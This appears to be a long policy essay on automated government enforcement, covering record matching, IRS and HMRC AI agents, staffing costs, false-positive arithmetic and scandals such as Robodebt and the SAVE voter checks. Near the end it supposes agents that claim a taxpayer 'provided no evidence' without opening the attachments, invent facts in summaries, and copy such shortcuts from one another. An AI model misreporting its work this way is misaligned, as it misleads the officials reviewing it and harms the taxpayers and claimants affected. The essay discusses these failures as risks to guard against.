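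The European Union creates its own second record to check farm subsidies. It pays many of them by the hectare, and farmers declare what they grow and where. Under the older method, officials inspected a sample of farms. With "checks by monitoring", the paying agency compares the declarations for all the fields with repeated images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. It matches the two by the field's location, much as tax matching uses the Social Security number. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, supported the change while the EU was designing its farm policy for 2021 to 2027. EU Reporter, a news outlet, writes that the auditors wanted the Commission to promote the method as a key control system. The auditors also found that paying agencies could not monitor a number of the requirements with Sentinel data alone. An image may show that a farmer has mown a meadow, for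 instance, but not what he sprayed on it.

The search for undeclared swimming pools works in a similar way. According to *Tax administration*, a summary by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the French tax authority uses AI to analyse aerial images and compares the results with taxpayers' declarations. Staff review the suspected anomalies. Greece's tax authority also looks for undeclared pools, using satellite images. The AI only turns a photograph into an entry such as "pool at this address", which an ordinary computer program can compare with the property records. Human review makes sense because software can mistake a blue tarpaulin for a pool, and a slightly misaligned map can put a pool in the neighbour's garden.

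### Violations that leave no mismatch

All five systems work only when a violation shows up as a difference between structured records, which have fixed entries such as a name, a date and an amount. At least one of the records has to come from someone who isn't involved in the violation, and the rule has to depend on the facts recorded. New checks have mostly had to wait for a new record, or for a law that gives an agency access to an existing one. Computing power is seldom the obstacle, given that the IRS was flagging 11 million returns a year in 1991.

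Cash income fails the condition because the person who might be cheating often keeps the only record of it. The DWP uses employers' payroll data from the tax office to work out Universal Credit. Its 2023 assessment found that incorrect payroll earnings caused overpayments equal to 0% of what it spent on employees, while incorrect income caused overpayments equal to 20% of what it spent on self-employed claimants. Some of this difference may come from honest mistakes, since a self-employed person has to work out a profit and an employee does not, but the payroll data very likely explains most of it. Better matching on its own can therefore make enforcement less equal, because it stops employees from hiding earnings but makes a builder who takes cash no easier to catch.

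Household composition is hard to check for a different reason. Many benefits depend on whether two adults live together as a couple. Address records can show that they share a home, but they might be partners, siblings, or a landlady and her lodger, and no database records which. According to CPAG's *DWP's targeted case review*, the DWP looks for undeclared couples and wrongly reported self-employment through its Targeted Case Review, which examines existing claims one at a time. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24% the DWP had expected. The reviews saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than the DWP had forecast. The DWP hopes to save £950 million through the banks, with much less laborious work.

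Improper business deductions can make the tax wrong even when the records agree. Suppose the freelancer with $8,000 of income declares all of it and then deducts $5,000 for a laptop and a trip to Florida. The client's report matches the return, so the computer finds no discrepancy. Receipts would prove that the freelancer bought the laptop and took the trip, but not whether either was for work. An examiner would have to ask what the trip was for and decide whether to believe the answer. Often the taxpayer hasn't clearly lied but disagrees with the IRS about what the law allows.

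Unsafe practices are even harder to check by matching records. A restaurant may have to log its refrigerator's temperature, but a cook who forgets to check can fill in the whole week on Friday, and nobody else has a record to compare with the log. A crate in front of a fire exit leaves no record at all. A sensor that sent the temperature straight to the regulator would let a computer check the refrigerator rule for every restaurant, much as aerial photographs made this possible for swimming pools. Someone or something would still have to look at the fire exit to find the crate.

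## How AI agents could investigate every case

Matching records can't settle questions like why the freelancer went to Florida, so somebody has to ask her. IRS examiners complete about half a million audits a year and don't have time for many more. AI agents could take over most of that work.

### From a flag to a draft decision

An agent is usually a language model working in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model the case file and a list of tools for tasks such as looking up earlier returns or drafting a letter. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the file, and the model reads the longer file and chooses again. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit the agency has set. The agency also controls the list of tools, so it can let an agent draft letters without letting it send any.

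Suppose the freelancer declared $8,000 of income and deducted $1,500 for a laptop and $3,500 for the trip, and a risk model flagged the return because the deductions were so large. The agent would start by gathering records. It might find that the client's report matches the declared income, and that the freelancer designs websites and claimed no travel in earlier years. Its letter could then ask only how much she uses the laptop for work and what the trip was for, so she wouldn't have to send every receipt she has.

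Her reply might be eleven photographed pages in no particular order. In one, a handwritten note, she says she uses the laptop for work about 60% of the time. The others include a $400 ticket for a two-day design conference, a $1,000 air fare and a hotel bill for seven nights at $300. A matching program can't process this, but a language model can read receipts and explanations in ordinary prose, so it can handle many of the cases that matching leaves out.

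Next, the agent applies the rules. Under US tax law, the freelancer can deduct the work share of the laptop, which is $900. She can deduct the air fare only if the trip was mainly for business. The conference took up only two of the seven days, so the trip looks more like a holiday, and the agent allows only the conference ticket and two nights at the hotel, another $1,000. Her deductions fall from $5,000 to $1,900, and she owes a little under $1,000 in extra tax. The agent then drafts its findings, ideally citing the page that supports each figure so that an official can check them quickly.

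But suppose the note also says that she spent the other five days meeting possible clients. If that is true, the trip was mainly for business, she can deduct all of it, and the extra tax falls to less than $200. Most of the money therefore depends on whether to believe her. The agent can send a second letter asking for names and emails at almost no cost, but two careful examiners could read the same emails and disagree. Agents make it much cheaper to reach that point in a case, without making the final judgement much easier.

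### What the IRS is building

The IRS is piloting an agent for part of this work. Jim Clifford, the agency's director of return integrity and compliance services, described it at a conference on 13 November 2026 (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, FedScoop). Machine-learning models already pick out unusual returns, which the IRS then compares with other data to find those with a high risk of identity theft or fraud. After that step, Clifford wants the agent to read and summarise what the taxpayer sends back, "build a case" and pass the file to an employee once it is ready for a decision. He described this as clerical work, such as organising letters, and said that people would always make the judgements.

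Clifford had no date for deployment but said the IRS would extend the tool to other parts of the agency once it had succeeded in tests. Bracken does not say how many cases are in the pilot, how often the agent makes mistakes, or whether it can write to taxpayers by itself. Much of what Clifford said concerned identity theft, where the main question is whether the filer is who they claim to be. That is usually easier to settle than the purpose of a trip, so success in the pilot would be only partial evidence that an agent can handle ordinary audits.

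Building a case is also more than clerical work, because an agent that condenses eleven pages into one has to decide what to leave out, and the employee may never look at the rest. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) discusses what records the IRS must keep so that taxpayers can find out what the agent omitted.

The IRS began using agents a year earlier. According to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), it introduced Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, in its legal department, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers who have problems with the agency. The agents search and summarise cases. Salesforce said they may not make final decisions or pay out money.

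The GAO's March 2026 review classed 43 of the IRS's 126 AI uses as tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those 43 were in operation in June 2025. Most of them give officials a risk score or recommend which cases to open.

The rise from ten reported uses in 2022 to 126 in 2025 also overstates the growth. GAO found that the IRS had started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025. The other 42 must have started earlier, so the true increase was closer to threefold than twelvefold. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a newer report that found hundreds of uses, some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for risk.

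An IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for prioritising audits, because the programme might no longer have the staff to conduct them. Officials also expected the fall in audits to weaken future models, which learn from the results of past audits. The IRS has also lost staff who build and supervise AI. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

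IRS leaders hope AI will make up for lost staff. In 2025, TIGTA reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help offset the staff cuts and increase tax collections. *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that the following spring the agency proposed a further cut and planned to use technology to make up the difference. In October 2026, its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026). The agency had hired more than 4,000 people so far that year, but its headcount had hardly changed since it cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025.

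The IRS has also lost skill that headcount figures do not show. Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* that TIGTA found the cuts had happened quickly and many experienced employees had left. If the agency uses AI agents, the remaining employees will have to judge the cases those agents prepare, and new recruits need much longer to learn to spot the errors in a draft than to learn to approve it.

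Revenue figures don't yet show whether the plan works. In April 2026 Bisignano told senators that enforcement revenue was up 12% for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). But about $2 billion had come from five cases, and automation probably had little to do with them. Some of the rise may also be a recovery from fiscal year 2025, when audit collections fell by $3.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

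Old computer systems are another obstacle. An agent can gather only the records its tools can reach, and the IRS keeps its main file on business taxpayers in a system written in a 60-year-old programming language. The agency is also using AI to help replace such systems. One employee told Government Executive (2026) that managers were "shoving AI at us" because they believed it would convert old systems very quickly, but that staff did not yet have the right tools.

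### Other agencies

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), is also buying AI tools for its caseworkers. In October 2026 it gave Salesforce a contract worth up to £2 billion over 15 years (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). The contract includes these tools, along with fraud analytics from another company, Quantexa. The caseworker tools could eventually do much of what the IRS wants from its pilot, though the analytics are closer to risk scoring.

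HMRC credits AI and data analysis with recovering or protecting £10 billion in one year, according to *La Hacienda británica recupera y evita perder 10.000 millones con IA* (Collosa, 2026). The figure combines AI with ordinary data analysis, so it is not evidence about agents in particular. It also combines money recovered with losses that HMRC believes it prevented, and it is hard to tell how much of the money HMRC would have collected anyway.

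In Australia, the best-known plans concern agents that act for individuals rather than for the government. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that the tax office and Services Australia, which pays benefits, are preparing for people to use AI agents to access their services. A claimant's agent and an agency's agent need similar abilities because both must read official letters, find documents and apply benefit rules. An agency that opens its systems to claimants' agents will also have done some of the technical work needed to use its own.

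Regulators have started adopting AI agents as well. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced agentic AI for all of its staff in *FDA Expands Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Agentic AI Deployment*. The agency listed inspections, compliance and reviews of new products among the possible uses, and made using it optional. An agent could read years of a factory's inspection reports and draft questions for the next visit, though a person would still have to make the visit.

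### How capable the models are

An agent that investigates tax returns needs to calculate tax correctly. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models could complete 51 simplified US tax returns when given all the necessary information. Every model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The models misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged whether people qualified for certain tax breaks.

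This objection to agents is weaker than it looks. The models dated from mid-2025, and an agent can pass the figures to the tax software that agencies already use instead of doing its own arithmetic. But the software can't correct a mistake about eligibility if the model has entered the wrong facts. A real case is also harder than the test, because the researchers supplied complete and truthful information, while an investigator has to find out what is missing or false.

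Other researchers tested whether AI can find the right rule. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spent months compiling the unemployment insurance rules of every state. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used their work as an answer key to test STARA, a research tool that searches statutes. STARA answered 83% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 64% and 58% for commercial tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw. The researchers then checked STARA's apparent mistakes and found that many were omissions by the government's lawyers, which raised its corrected score to 92%.

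STARA found rules that specialists had missed after months of work, but 92% accuracy per question is still low for deciding cases. If a benefit claim depends on five such questions and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The test also covered only what the law says, while a benefits officer has to apply it to, for example, someone whose hours changed twice last month and whose employer gives a different reason for her dismissal than she does.

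An investigation also requires many steps in a row. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimated that the length was doubling every 3.6 months.

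An examiner also spends almost exactly 27 hours on an average in-person audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that a computer or a person can check. A model can often run a program to see whether it works, but it has no such test for whether a freelancer really met clients in Florida. A success rate of one in two would also be far too low for sending out tax bills. Models succeed much more often on shorter tasks, and most audits by mail are short, so mail audits look like the best place for agents to start.

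The cost of using the models is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. A tax case costs much more than one exam question because the agent has to read long documents and repeat its loop many times. Agencies may also spend some of the savings on models that make fewer mistakes.

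None of these tests measures how often an agent's findings in real cases are correct. A tax office could measure this fairly easily with random research audits like the Danish ones. It could give an agent the same returns and replies the auditors had, without their conclusions, and compare the agent's findings with theirs. This would show how often the agent misses violations and how often it accuses honest people.

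### What it would cost to check 150 million returns

Americans file roughly 150 million individual tax returns a year. Suppose an agent could check each one against everything the IRS already holds about the taxpayer, for $1 per return. It would then write only to people whose returns still looked wrong so, in the terms used earlier, it would screen everyone but investigate only those it flagged. Writing to everyone would cost taxpayers $3 billion in time if each of the 150 million spent an hour, valued at $20, on a reply.

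At $1 a return, the agent would cost $150 million a year, or about 1.3% of the IRS's $11.2 billion appropriation for fiscal year 2026 (Tax Policy Center 2026). That is more than the agency has been spending on AI, since the IRS told GAO that its two main AI units spent a little over $58 million in fiscal year 2024. The $1 is an assumption, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. At $10 a return, the total would be $1.5 billion, which the IRS could still afford if Congress thought it worthwhile.

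Suppose the agent flags 5% of returns and prepares a case for each. That makes 7.5 million cases, five times as many as all the audits and matching cases that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2025. If an official approves every decision, as Clifford promises for the pilot, the number of staff needed depends on how long each review takes. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, the reviews would take about 1,000 staff-years at 15 minutes a case, or about 21,000 at five hours a case.

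Both review times are plausible. The IRS programme that prepares returns for people who didn't file needed roughly 17 minutes of staff time per case in 2015, but those cases involved little to dispute. An official who reviews the freelancer's trip carefully has to read all eleven pages, decide whether to believe the note and perhaps phone her. Five hours would still be less than a fifth of the time an average in-person audit takes.

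A real caseload would mix short and long reviews. The table's mixed case assumes that four reviews in five take 15 minutes and the fifth takes five hours. The table's second row replaces the 5% with 20 million flagged returns, roughly the number the IRS's matching programs were already flagging about a decade ago.

| Returns flagged | Staff-years at 15 minutes each | Staff-years for the mixture | Staff-years at 5 hours each |
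|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million (5%) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 million (13%) | 2,800 | 13,300 | 55,600 |

The IRS has about 75,000 employees and could probably find 1,000 reviewers among them. Finding 21,000 would mean reassigning more than a quarter of its staff, or rehiring three-quarters of the roughly 28,000 people that Government Executive reports it has pushed out. In the mixture, the one case in five that needs five hours takes up 83% of the reviewers' time. An agency that wants to know how many reviewers it needs should therefore find out how many of its cases involve a real dispute, which matters much more than the average length of a case.

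The reviewers also cost more than the agent. An hour of in-person audit costs about $186 with overheads, based on figures from Boning and colleagues. At that rate, 15-minute reviews would cost around $350 million a year, more than twice as much as the agent, and five-hour reviews would cost about $7 billion. If the price of AI fell 13-fold again next year, the agent's cost would drop from $150 million to about $12 million, but the reviewers' cost would stay the same.

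The bottleneck therefore moves from investigation to approval, and cases then also queue for appeals and collection. If one person in 20 challenged the result, the appeals office would receive 375,000 cases a year. The AI agents it already uses might help it read them, but a person would still have to decide each case.

An agency with too few reviewers can flag fewer people, which brings back selective enforcement, or it can shorten the reviews. At five minutes a case, 7.5 million reviews would need only about 350 staff-years, so managers would be tempted to shorten them whether or not reviewers can find mistakes in that time. The agency could also let the agent decide easy cases alone and save its officials for the hard ones, but it would then need a reliable way to tell which cases are easy. The freelancer's case, for example, would look easy to an agent that left the sentence about meeting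 clients out of its summary.

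## Errors when a whole population is checked

An agent that leaves one sentence out of its summary might cost a freelancer $800 in tax she doesn't owe. An agency that checks everybody will make many such mistakes, even with a good agent. The share of its accusations that are wrong also depends heavily on how common real violations are.

### Why a good check can be wrong most of the time

Let b be the base rate, the share of people who have broken the rule. Let s be the share of violators that the check flags, and a the share of innocent people that it flags. These innocent people are false positives. Out of N people, the check flags bsN violators and (1 − b)aN innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, is therefore

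precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)a).

Suppose an agency checks 100 million people with a tool that flags 90% of violators and 2% of everyone else.

| Base rate | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 70% |
| 0.5% | 450,000 | 1.99 million | 18% |
| 0.05% | 45,000 | 2.0 million | 2% |

The tool has the same error rates in every row, but at a base rate of 0.5%, four out of five flags are wrong. For 70% of flags to be correct again, the agency would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

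Agencies that examine few people partly avoid this problem by picking groups in which violations are common. If an agency extends the same check from its most suspicious cases to everyone, a smaller share of the people it flags are violators. That share falls further if universal checks deter violations, because there are fewer violators to find.

A false flag does little harm if an official looks into it and drops it, but much more if the agency demands an answer and treats silence as guilt. At the 0.5% base rate, if a fifth of the innocent people flagged did not reply, the agency would sanction 398,000 of them, nearly as many as the 450,000 violators it flagged.

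### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office gave the benefits agency, Centrelink, a yearly total. From 2015, Centrelink spread that total evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could produce payslips, Centrelink would bill her for the difference.

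The software did what officials had designed it to do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Officials had also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Staff could previously get payslips from employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years before.

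Australia's Federal Court said in its 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, repaid the money, and settled the class action for A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

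In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that made findings of fraud. As a US federal appeals court described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and in some cases averaged earnings over a quarter. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest.

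The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reversed about 44% of some 31,000 findings in which staff had taken part, so human involvement helped but still left a very high error rate. Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to a further $20 million settlement. Better matching would have reduced the number of questionnaires, but treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent to deceive was a policy choice.

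### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the worst harm came from how the tax office responded to the errors it found. Parents could claim an allowance towards childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax office often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €100 short could owe all €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters and therefore refused them a normal repayment plan.

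The tax office used a risk-scoring model that helped select the victims. The model learned from past applications and sent the applications it scored highest to staff for review. It used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewers could not see why a score was high, so they had little chance of noticing that an applicant's nationality had contributed to it.

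A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing demands for years, but ruled in October 2019 that the tax office could ask for a proportionate amount. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000. A perfectly accurate and unbiased model would have spared many innocent parents, but a parent who really was €100 short would still have faced a €10,000 bill.

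### British families and their flights

Child Benefit is generally available only to people who live in the UK, so HMRC wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how a successful pilot turned into a failure. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched payroll records for signs that these people were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of the claimants it investigated ineligible.

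Roughly 1,430 enquiries were mistaken, nearly two in five of the total, even though the false-positive rate among eligible people in the sample was only about 0.7%.

When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, it lacked the experienced staff it had planned to use. It judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, but continued to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The Home Office's search had also grown from one year of travel to five, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. For travel to most European countries, claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

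The passenger data recorded plans to fly, so a cancelled holiday could look like emigration. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland seemed never to have returned. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee by letter that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. Overall, HMRC found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible.

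Even the 39% may be too high. The share HMRC had found ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December, when it had closed 13,800 cases, to 41% by the end of February. If HMRC kept the pilot's rule of ending the benefit of anyone who did not reply, some of the 9,300 may be eligible people who never answered. Later reconsiderations have already reduced the number found ineligible from 9,600 to 9,300.

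HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic, and at first opened only 50 cases a week. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. As of April, 51 people had received compensation, £3,200 in total.

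### Citizenship checks on American voters

Noncitizens are so rare on American voter rolls that even a very accurate check produces many false accusations. Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a Department of Homeland Security system originally meant to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. The Trump administration expanded it in 2025 so that states could check their voter rolls in bulk. By May 2026 it had processed at least 67 million registrations, according to the Associated Press' *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026).

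Texas ran 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. According to state results quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), 578 of them, or 21%, were citizens. That is a false-positive rate of about one in 31,000, hundreds of times lower than in the tool imagined above, but the flags were still unreliable because so few voters were noncitizens. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that a Utah audit of more than two million voter records found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. At the Texas false-positive rate, checking Utah's voters would flag about 64 citizens, more than the 52 noncitizens and likely noncitizens the audit found.

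The 21% is a minimum, because it counts only people whose citizenship somebody confirmed. In Friedman and Orey's later study for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The centre thinks the true share is likely higher. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters in four jurisdictions, but the one in five is a share of the flagged voters, not the false-positive rate. Among all the voters checked, SAVE wrongly flagged about one in 25,000.

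Local results varied widely. ProPublica's *Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that more than half of the 74 voters flagged in Boone County, Missouri, were citizens. A member of the county clerk's staff had helped one of those citizens register at his naturalisation ceremony. In Georgia, part of the problem was labelling. The department announced about 2,500 noncitizen voters there, but most had only applied to register and were not on the rolls, according to Groves (2026) in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*.

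Many errors come from missing or outdated records. Of the 578 Texans, 506 were identified as citizens after someone added passport information to SAVE. Some citizens, such as those born abroad to American parents, have no federal record of their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). The agency that runs SAVE reported 98% accuracy, but only for its manual checks of flagged people. Accuracy is also a poor measure for whole voter rolls, because a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about more than 99.99% of Utah's voters.

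State officials made the effects of these errors worse. The Texas Secretary of State sent the lists to counties and told them to demand proof of citizenship and remove people who did not respond, The Texas Tribune found. One voter near Dallas had 30 days to send a document such as a passport or birth certificate, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through the state's driver's licence agency, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps a copy. The Secretary of State's office had not checked those records before sending out the lists, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. It checked them afterwards and told counties to reinstate voters they had wrongly removed.

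### Which of these faults agents would fix

AI agents could fix the failures that came from not checking another record. An agent could have asked the driver's licence agency about each of the 2,724 Texans in an afternoon, if the law allowed it. HMRC dropped its payroll check because it lacked people with enough judgement to read the records, which is the kind of work agents are meant to do. An agent could also have read a Robodebt recipient's explanation that she had worked for only half the year, and written to her employer to ask for the payslips.

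Having an agent investigate each flag could greatly improve precision. Suppose an agent investigates all 2.44 million people flagged at the 0.5% base rate, confirming 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirming 10% of the false ones. That leaves 405,000 violators and 199,000 innocent people, so precision rises from 18% to 67%. But precision improves this much only if the agent's mistakes are largely unrelated to the ones that caused the flags. An agent that consults the same outdated citizenship record will confirm nearly every false flag. Even at 67% precision, the agency would be about to send 199,000 innocent people an adverse decision, meaning one that leaves them worse off.

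Agents would not fix a bad rule. A Dutch agent instructed to reclaim the full allowance would have found more parents who were €100 short, and found them sooner. An agent in Michigan might have written a clearer questionnaire, but people who never saw it would still have been labelled fraudsters after ten days without a reply. These schemes did more harm because each case took little staff time. The agencies could not have sent so many demands if an official had had to work on each one.

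Agents could also introduce errors. If 500 examiners each have a 2% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten of them will probably get it wrong, and colleagues may notice that their decisions look odd. If one model with the same 2% chance handles every case, it will either misread the rule for everyone it covers or for no one. The expected number of errors is the same, but if the model is wrong, there are no correct decisions to compare with its own. A second agent built on the same model is a weak safeguard because it will probably misread the rule too. But an agency that discovers the mistake can find and correct all the affected files at once, which would be much harder with the scattered errors of ten examiners.

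Invented facts are hard to find afterwards. A language model that summarises a phone call may write that the claimant "moved out in March" when she gave no date. The next agent, and later the official, will treat this as evidence. Links to the source help if someone follows them, but there is no source to link to when the summary is the only record of the call.

Agents might also copy shortcuts from one another. Suppose one agent records that a taxpayer "provided no evidence" without opening the attachments, and an official approves the case. If the agency lets agents read one another's finished cases to make their decisions consistent, other agents could copy the shortcut.

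Agencies need good records of their own testing to catch such problems, and the IRS has not always kept them. In September 2026, TIGTA reported on how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI models. Four of the five cases it examined had no testing documentation, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said that staff had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting or standardising them. Five cases are too few to describe the whole agency. Missing documents don't prove that the data were bad, but without them an outsider or a new employee cannot tell. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November 2026.

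### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

Agencies usually answer these worries by promising that an official will make the final decision. Experiments give mixed evidence on how much protection this offers.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

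Real caseworkers can be better at resisting wrong recommendations than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history, which gave them grounds for disagreeing that an official who sees only an agent's summary lacks.

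People may not trust machines more than they trust human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer who defers equally to both will still let an agent's errors through, and an agent can make far more of them than a human expert can.

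Better agents could make reviewers worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality for judging job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. Similarly, a tax official who has just reviewed 99 correct drafts has good reason to skim the next one. Human review therefore seems most useful when the official has the original documents and enough time, which is the expensive kind of review in the earlier staffing estimates.

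### Unequal audits and unequal errors

An agency can also treat groups unequally without recording who belongs to them. The IRS does not collect data on race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods. It found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for tax year 2014. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers.

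Differences in underreported tax do not explain the gap in audit rates between Black claimants and others. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing cases, and found that a model designed to find the most underreported tax would not have audited Black claimants at higher rates. The IRS's choice of goal mattered more. A model designed to avoid audits that end with no change ranks a return with a 90% chance of a $1,000 mistake above one with a 50% chance of a $5,000 mistake, although the average mistake is $900 for the first and $2,500 for the second. The larger mistakes often involve business income, which Black claimants reported less often. Focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax also widened the gap, as did limiting the number of complicated returns audited.

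Precision is therefore not a safe goal by itself. An agency can raise it by concentrating on simple mistakes that are easy to prove, and the people who make those mistakes may be disproportionately poor or Black. The agency also has a practical reason to focus on simple mistakes, because business returns take longer to audit and need more skilled examiners. That reason weakens if AI agents make complicated audits cheap.

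In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the finding about Black taxpayers. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the earned income tax credit and some similar credits, and would test changes to how it selected the rest.

Investigating everyone would remove the gap in audit rates between groups, but errors would still be more common among people whose circumstances fit the records worst. SAVE is more likely to be wrong about naturalised citizens, whose citizenship has changed, than about people born in the United States. HMRC applied the same rule about flights to the whole country, and 90% of the people it investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere.

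## Discretion and leniency when every violation is visible

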